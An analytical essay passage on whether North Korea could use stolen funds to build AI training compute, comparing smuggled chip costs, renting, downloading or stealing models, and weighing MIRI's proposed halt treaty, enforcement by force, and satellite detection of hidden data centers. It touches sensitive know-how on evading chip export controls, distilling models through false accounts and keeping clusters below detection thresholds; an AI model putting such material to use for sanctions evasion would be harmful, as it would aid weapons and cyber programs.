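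North Korea generates enough electricity to run any of these clusters. The South Korean government estimates that the North generates roughly 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 2,850 megawatts. The largest cluster in the table would use just under 4% of that, and a cluster bought with the same budget at double the list price would use about 2%. Electricity for a 100-day run on the largest cluster would cost only about $26 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

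Unreliable electricity would be a bigger problem than the amount available, because North Korea's grid suffers frequent cuts. After a cut, a training run has to restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since then. The government would probably have to give the cluster its own power station, which would make it easier to spot from above.

### Compared with the frontier

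The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates that the model, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Even at list price, the $3.5 billion budget would buy less compute than that, and at double the list price it would buy about a third of it.

Frontier models have grown since then, though their developers rarely publish the figures. Epoch AI finds that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace continued after Grok 4, the largest run would now be around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Amazon's New Carlisle data center in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, could come close to that. It has at least the computing power of 700,000 H100s and could perform 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days under the table's assumptions. But developers seldom devote a whole site to one run, so a reasonable range for the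 largest runs in 2026 is 1 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A North Korean run using $3.5 billion of chips bought at double the usual price would be 6 to 30 times smaller. At six times the usual price, it would be roughly 20 to 90 times smaller.

The same budget would come closer to matching older models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training took 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023, and 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, from early 2025. In training compute alone, North Korea could match GPT-4 Turbo with $1 billion if it paid double the price, and come close to GPT-4.5 with $3.5 billion if it paid six times the price.

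Billions of dollars would not pay for a frontier run if a state can't rent chips, because it would have to buy the whole cluster before it could train anything. The most expensive runs cost hundreds of millions, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, but that figure includes only the chips' depreciation during the run. If a company uses its chips for four years, a 100-day run accounts for about 7% of their price, and the company uses them for other work the rest of the time.

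Frontier AI companies also spend far more. New Carlisle, the largest AI data center in November 2026, cost about $35 billion, ten times the larger budget, and had about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). With cooling, it would use more than 40% of North Korea's electricity. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should be more than twice as large by 2028.

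Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, $3.5 billion would last about a month. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, as SpaceX disclosed while preparing to sell shares. Quartz (2026) reports an estimated investment of more than $400 billion in Stargate, OpenAI's data center program with Oracle and SoftBank.

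### If North Korea could rent

Renting chips would increase the compute North Korea could get for its money more than any discount on smuggled chips. At $7.19 per chip-hour, $3.5 billion would rent about 200,000 B300s for 100 days. They could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is enough for a single training run at the 2026 frontier and twelve times as much as the chips North Korea could buy at double the list price could perform. Even $1 billion would pay for a training run slightly larger than Grok 4's.

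But a customer renting that many chips could not stay anonymous, because it would need nearly half the capacity of the world's largest AI data center. It might also struggle to rent that many at once at any price, since a few companies have already reserved most of the capacity at the large sites. Smaller rentals spread across many data centers would be easier to hide but poorly suited to training one large model.

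The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu found that such runs accounted for 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and for 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The companies spent the rest on experiments, artificial training data and models they never released. A buyer that keeps its chips can do this other work during the rest of the year, and the table's 100-day runs leave about the right amount of time for it. A renter has to pay for the extra hours, so if North Korea spent 77% to 90% of a $3.5 billion rental budget on this other work, its final run would be only 2 to 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

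### What Chinese labs did with less money

MiniMax and Z.ai show that a developer can make a good model for much less than $1 billion. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June. Only about $30 million of each company's spending went to final training runs. Both have published most of their models.

They got far more for their money than North Korea would, because both mainly rented computing at ordinary prices. Denain and Wu assume a rate of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for Nvidia's H800 chip. At about $2.10, MiniMax's $141 million would have rented about 7,600 H800s for a year. If North Korea spent $1 billion on B300s at six times the list price, it would get the computing power of only about 3,800 H800s. It would own its chips and might use them for three years or more, but it would still pay several times as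 much for the same amount of computing.

MiniMax may also have saved money by training its models on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. North Korea could try the same through false accounts.

No developer has published the training compute of the best open-weight models of late 2026. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the cost. If such a model used 100 billion parameters per token and trained on 40 trillion tokens, the run would take

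6 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

These sizes are guesses, but they are plausible for a leading Chinese lab. With $1 billion, North Korea could afford a run of that size at twice the list price, but not at six times. It would have little reason to try, because it could download the finished model.

### How far better algorithms would stretch the budget

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) used results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the same chips become about 2.8 times as useful in a year and 8 times in two.

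At that rate, North Korea could use $3.5 billion of chips bought at double the price to match a late-2026 frontier model after about 20 to 40 months, between mid-2028 and early 2030. At six times the price, it would take roughly 33 to 52 months.

The gap with the frontier would still widen, because frontier developers use the same improvements and also multiply their compute by about five each year. Over two years, better algorithms would make everyone's chips eight times as useful, but frontier developers would also be using 25 times as much compute.

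North Korea might not get the full eightfold gain. Companies now keep many of their best methods secret, and a small research community would take longer to reproduce them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured improvement appears only at large scale, so developers with little compute gain less. But AI tools now help with the research, and the pace of improvement may have increased since 2023.

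The cost of running models has fallen even faster than the cost of training them. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. North Korea could therefore get much more use out of the same number of chips over time, even if it never trained a large model.

### Downloading a model

The best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, are some months behind the frontier. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has about 2,300. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which means one server can run it and answer many requests at once.

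With $3.5 billion, North Korea could buy about 2,200 such servers at double the list price, or about 730 at six times the list price. South Korea estimates that the North has around 10,000 people in cyber operations, so even 730 servers would provide one for every 14 people. For hacking, fraud, translation and weapons engineering, running a stronger model on these servers would probably be much more useful than training a weaker one itself.

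The state could also train the downloaded model further. The 17,500 chips it could buy at double the price might perform more operations in 100 days than the developer used to train the original model, enough to improve it considerably at particular tasks. But the hard part is knowing what to train it on, and the download usually does not include the training data or the full training code.

Downloading a good model some months behind the frontier would not let North Korea overtake the frontier developers. It could skip many experiments by copying what already works, but once it had caught up with the published models, it would need to run its own. Experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and North Korea would have a small fraction of the frontier developers' chips. The downloaded model could help with the research, but frontier developers have better models and far more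 chips to run them on.

### Stealing a model

Stealing a frontier model would immediately close the gap of several months. There is no public evidence that North Korean hackers have done so. If they did, they would get a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and many times that in experiments, and no bank or exchange could freeze it.

North Korea would still need chips to run the model, but hundreds of servers would be enough for serious use. The parameters alone would not show how the developer had made them. If the hackers also took the training code and the records of past experiments, North Korea could learn which methods work and avoid much of the cost of finding out itself. Even then, it could not repeat the largest training runs with the chips in the table. It would also fall behind as the developer released new models, unless the hackers could break in again.

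### Compared with the nuclear program

North Korea's whole nuclear and missile program may have cost about $11 billion over several decades, and perhaps $600 million a year recently. $3.5 billion would be almost a third of that total, which paid for dozens of warheads and the missiles to carry them. In AI, $3.5 billion would buy between 1% and 5% of the computing power one company was using at the end of 2025.

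If North Korea spent $600 million on AI every year instead, it could add about 3,000 B300s a year at double the list price, or 1,000 at six times the list price. It would still fall further behind each year, because Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Part of the difference is that most of the money for a data center would have to be spent in foreign currency. North Korea built its nuclear facilities largely with domestic materials and labor. It could do the same for a data center's buildings and perhaps its power station, but it would have to import the servers and networking equipment. These make up about two-thirds of the cost at normal prices, and would make up more than 90% with a sixfold markup on the servers.

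### Which assumptions matter most

The next table shows how much compute the $3.5 billion budget would buy when one assumption changes at a time. The starting point is a markup of 2, which gives 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Assumption | Range | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling markup | 6 to 1.5 times | 0.6 to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Length of the run | 60 to 180 days | 1.0 to 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Utilization | 0.15 to 0.35 | 1.0 to 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
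| Hardware share | 0.3 to 0.6 | 1.3 to 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The markup has the largest effect and is the number that enforcement can change. With the most favorable markup, utilization and hardware share, a 100-day run would reach 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 4's training used. With the least favorable values, it would reach 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Launderers' fees would shrink the budget, and every result would fall in the same proportion. An inexperienced team might also have to train with 16-bit numbers, which are easier to work with but would halve the chips' speed.

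If North Korea had to buy its cluster, none of these changes would bring it up to the late-2026 frontier. North Korea could reach that frontier only by renting chips, and only for a single run.

The formulas also assume that North Korea could buy as many chips as it could pay for, which is probably their least realistic assumption. At double the list price, the larger budget would pay for 17,500 chips, an eighth of the best-known estimate of what all smugglers brought into China in 2024. According to 方, resellers in Shenzhen were saying by December 2026 that B300 servers had sold out and that buyers had to settle for older chips. Caijing followed a middleman who had a wealthy backer and spent two months looking for B300s there. He met dozens of other middlemen but completed no deals.

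## Arguments over whether the nuclear case applies to AI

A cluster far too small to train a frontier model could still break a halt agreement. The most detailed proposal for such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. About 100 of Nvidia's B300 chips could pass that limit in 100 days. At the prices sellers in China were asking in late November 2026, the servers would cost about $44 million, and North Korea has stolen many times that amount.

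A run of that size would not produce superintelligence. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train its V3 model in 2024. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict which run will produce a dangerous model, and because improving algorithms let the same amount of compute produce more capable models. A state outside the agreement could therefore exceed the agreement's limits for little money and still be very far from superintelligence.

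### What the draft would do about non-members

Scher and colleagues treat North Korea as a warning. They credit the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it, and North Korea joined and then left. The world has so far survived those four failures. They compare the danger from a single superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange, so by their standard one failure would be enough to defeat a halt on developing it.

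The proposed halt agreement would therefore require more of its members than the NPT does. Nuclear-armed members of the NPT promise not to help other countries get nuclear weapons. Members of the halt agreement would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop superintelligence in countries that had not joined. They would normally refuse to sell those countries AI chips or the equipment to make them. Even ordinary processors would need approval if made with a 28-nanometer or newer process. That process dates from about 2011, so the rule would cover the main chips in nearly all modern phones and computers. Non-members could still rent AI chips in member countries under supervision, though the proposal would also allow members to ban this.

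If a state seemed to be working toward superintelligence anyway, members would normally start with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions": sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It would have to announce its targets and the conditions for ending the attack, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change the government. The other members would agree not to retaliate.

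The authors also wrote their withdrawal rules with North Korea in mind. A country can quit the NPT at three months' notice and keep what it has built. Under the draft, it would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The authors concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They suggest that members could go further and require new AI chips to stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licenses. Plutonium can't be disabled this way, but the authors think secure controls of this kind for chips would take another two to five years of research.

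### Whether members would attack a nuclear-armed state

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was an early advocate of using force to uphold a halt to AI development. In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wanted governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" in a country outside the agreement. He also wanted them to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

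In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) imagines that North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. He says diplomats should first make clear that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, since it would not survive the response, and he thinks the threat of retaliation should not stop the attack.

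The precedents offer little support for this. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025, and Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges. Neither country had nuclear weapons. The United States considered bombing North Korea's Yongbyon reactor in 1994, when the country had enough plutonium for one or two bombs at most, and chose to negotiate because a strike could have started a war. Sabotage by hacking would be less dangerous but may not work. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried a version of Stuxnet on North Korea and failed because the country was too isolated for the attackers to reach the machines.

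The nuclear arsenal that North Korea paid for under sanctions would therefore also help protect a data center. Yudkowsky's plan depends on leaders fearing superintelligence more than nuclear retaliation, and no government has yet acted as if it fears superintelligence more.

### The 21 years before the first test

Some supporters of a halt find the same history reassuring. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and first tested a bomb 21 years later, in 2006, even though it badly wanted one. It mines its own uranium but makes no advanced chips. These supporters argue that if a treaty could delay its bomb for two decades, a ban on chip sales might delay an AI program for longer.

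The NPT was only partly responsible for that delay. Its inspectors caught North Korea understating its plutonium, but the eight-year freeze that followed was a separate deal, which the United States and its partners had to pay for. North Korea tested a bomb less than four years after it left the treaty in January 2003.

A long delay is also worth less in AI, because the amount of compute a developer needs keeps falling. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and specialists think modern designs use roughly 4, so a new nuclear state needs almost as much as the United States did in 1945. In AI, Scher and colleagues assume that the requirement falls threefold each year, about the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. If a model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, the time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough would be

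log(1,000) ÷ log(3) ≈ 6.3 years.

Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. If the threefold annual decline in the requirement somehow lasted 21 years, the requirement would fall by a factor of ten billion. This is not a forecast, but it shows that a ban on chips could not last as long as the NPT did if research continued at its present pace.

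In a post on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, MIRI's Technical Governance Team accepts part of this objection. Algorithmic progress outside the coalition could, in the extreme case, cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but the team thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research to get that far.

That is probably right for a country like North Korea. The threefold rate comes from many thousands of researchers worldwide, who use enormous amounts of compute for experiments. The draft would ban most of that research in member countries and forbid members to fund, teach or publish it for anyone else. North Korea has few AI researchers and would have few chips for experiments, so it would surely move much more slowly on its own.

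Outside help could shorten the wait. The MIRI team worries that even a few leading researchers could make a large difference if they moved to a country outside the agreement. Few would move to North Korea, but its hackers could steal unpublished methods.

A state could also use downloaded AI models for the research. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem good enough to help much. That judgment quickly became outdated, since leading AI companies now rely on AI for a growing share of their research. No treaty can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so the later a halt begins, the better the models North Korea would already have to assist its research.

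### Whether a state would want superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that a government that understood the danger would not build superintelligence. Their case appears in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. They think building superintelligence would be as suicidal as starting one.

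The comparison is weaker than it looks. North Korea's nuclear weapons serve their purpose, deterring an attack, without being fired. Its leaders' restraint in using them suggests that they want to live, but they showed no such restraint in acquiring them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, superintelligence can't be kept safely as a deterrent, because building it would kill everyone. A leader who believed this would have no reason to build it.

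The danger of extinction from AI would deter a leader only if he believed it was likely. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a leader might go ahead if he saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Even a well-informed leader could see the odds as similar, since Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%. A ruler who expected to lose power otherwise might accept that risk.

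Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, put the argument from motive in terms of game theory. Two states each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. In their example, each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then the better choice if

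10*p* > 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. A state would hold back even if it rather distrusted its rival. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and they conclude that a treaty would need only imperfect monitoring and probably little enforcement. They cite Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes as an example of the enforcement that others wrongly think necessary.

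The result depends on the 2 points for racing alone. If a leader thinks winning the race is worth 12, he does better by racing, whether or not the other side holds back. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that they assume, rather than argue, that governments are rational and well informed. They also have the United States and China in mind, because they expect that only states with great resources could attempt superintelligence. Their model gives little guidance about a small dictatorship where one man decides whether to race.

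North Korea is more likely to want ordinary AI for hacking, fraud and weapons. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any treaty could control AI in general, because military and civilian uses look alike. MIRI's draft would let members keep running existing models on monitored chips, which gives countries a reason to join. To join, North Korea would have to let inspectors stay at its data centers, but it has twice expelled nuclear inspectors, so it would probably stay out and buy chips illegally.

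The coalition would then have trouble telling what those chips were for, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the draft's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. For further training of an existing model, the limit is only 10²³ FLOP. Two servers with eight B300s each could exceed that in about two months, so North Korea could break the rule by adapting a downloaded model to write better malware. Coalition members would then have to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed country over a hacking tool. If they didn't, their next threat would be less believable.

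### Treating AI chips like enriched uranium

Another proposal is to keep advanced AI chips from dangerous states, whatever they want them for. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should guard these chips as they guard enriched uranium. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect the United States and China to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with AI, and they do not propose a halt treaty. Because such threats work only on rational governments, the three also want to keep chips away from terrorists and "small pariah states".

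Under their plan, a seller of high-end chips would need a license that identified each buyer, and officials would visit data centers to check that the chips were still there. Chips could also check their own location and shut down if someone took them across a forbidden border. AI companies would have to protect the parameters of their most capable models from theft.

Chips are easier to control than uranium in some ways. North Korea could mine uranium and build a reactor at home, but it can't copy an AI chip factory. According to MIRI, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all AI processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them, and three companies dominate the market for the fast memory they need. AI chips also fail or become obsolete within years, while plutonium lasts for millennia, so North Korea would have to keep finding new suppliers.

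Companies sell AI chips by the million, whereas enriched uranium has never been an ordinary commercial product. Smugglers have already moved many thousands of AI chips into China, which also makes some of its own.

Model parameters fit the comparison worst, because anyone who has a copy can make another for almost nothing. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that already exceeded the training limit they propose by mid-2025. They think it is no longer feasible to stop people from using the many that developers had already published.

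### Whether a data center could stay hidden

Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily find undeclared data centers. Scher and colleagues are more cautious. They expect that intelligence agencies would easily find a site with 100,000 H100 chips and would probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and think one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

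North Korea's possible purchases fall across this range. At six times the list price, $3.5 billion would buy B300s with the computing power of about 13,000 H100s, which outsiders would probably notice. At the same price, $1 billion would buy the equivalent of about 4,000 H100s, which they might not notice. About 100 B300s, equivalent to about 230 H100s, could break the draft's training limit and would fit in an ordinary building. Satellites are therefore much better at finding a serious attempt to reach the frontier than at enforcing the draft's limits.

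Nuclear facilities can be hard to find too. The centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, the most closely watched site in the country, stayed secret until Hecker's visit in 2010. But seismologists abroad detect a nuclear test within minutes, while a successful training run produces no comparable signal. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry that threats of sabotage keep the peace only while governments can see each other's AI projects. They think governments can see them well today because frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but that this could change.

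### Whether a great power would shelter the violator

Hendrycks and colleagues group pariah states with terrorists, but North Korea, unlike most terrorists, has had support from two states with a veto in the Security Council. China relaxed its enforcement of the trade bans, and Russia ended the work of the Panel of Experts while buying North Korean shells.

Under MIRI's earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a council of 15 countries would have decided by majority vote whether to inspect a suspicious site, so no single government could have prevented an inspection. Under its November 2025 draft, the council starts with only the United States and China, and both must agree. Russia would have no veto, but China could block an inspection in North Korea if North Korea joined, and the United States could block one in an allied country. If North Korea stayed out, it would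 not have to admit inspectors, and much would depend on whether China helped to cut it off.

Under the draft, a member can take protective action without the council's approval, even if an inspection has been blocked. The council reviews the action afterward and can condemn it only if the United States and China both agree. If China blocked the inspection of a site, the rules would therefore still allow the United States to bomb it. This would be a dangerous way to settle a dispute, because the United States would be attacking China's neighbor and ally based on American intelligence that China might not believe.

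Supporters of a halt can reply that China would not want to protect such a project. North Korea's missiles threaten the United States far more than they threaten China, but an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger both equally. This difference from the nuclear case matters only if Chinese leaders believe in the danger and think North Korea is close to creating it. If they see only a few servers running hacking software, they may protect North Korea much as they do now. Governments' interests also change, as Russia's did once it needed shells, and Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades.
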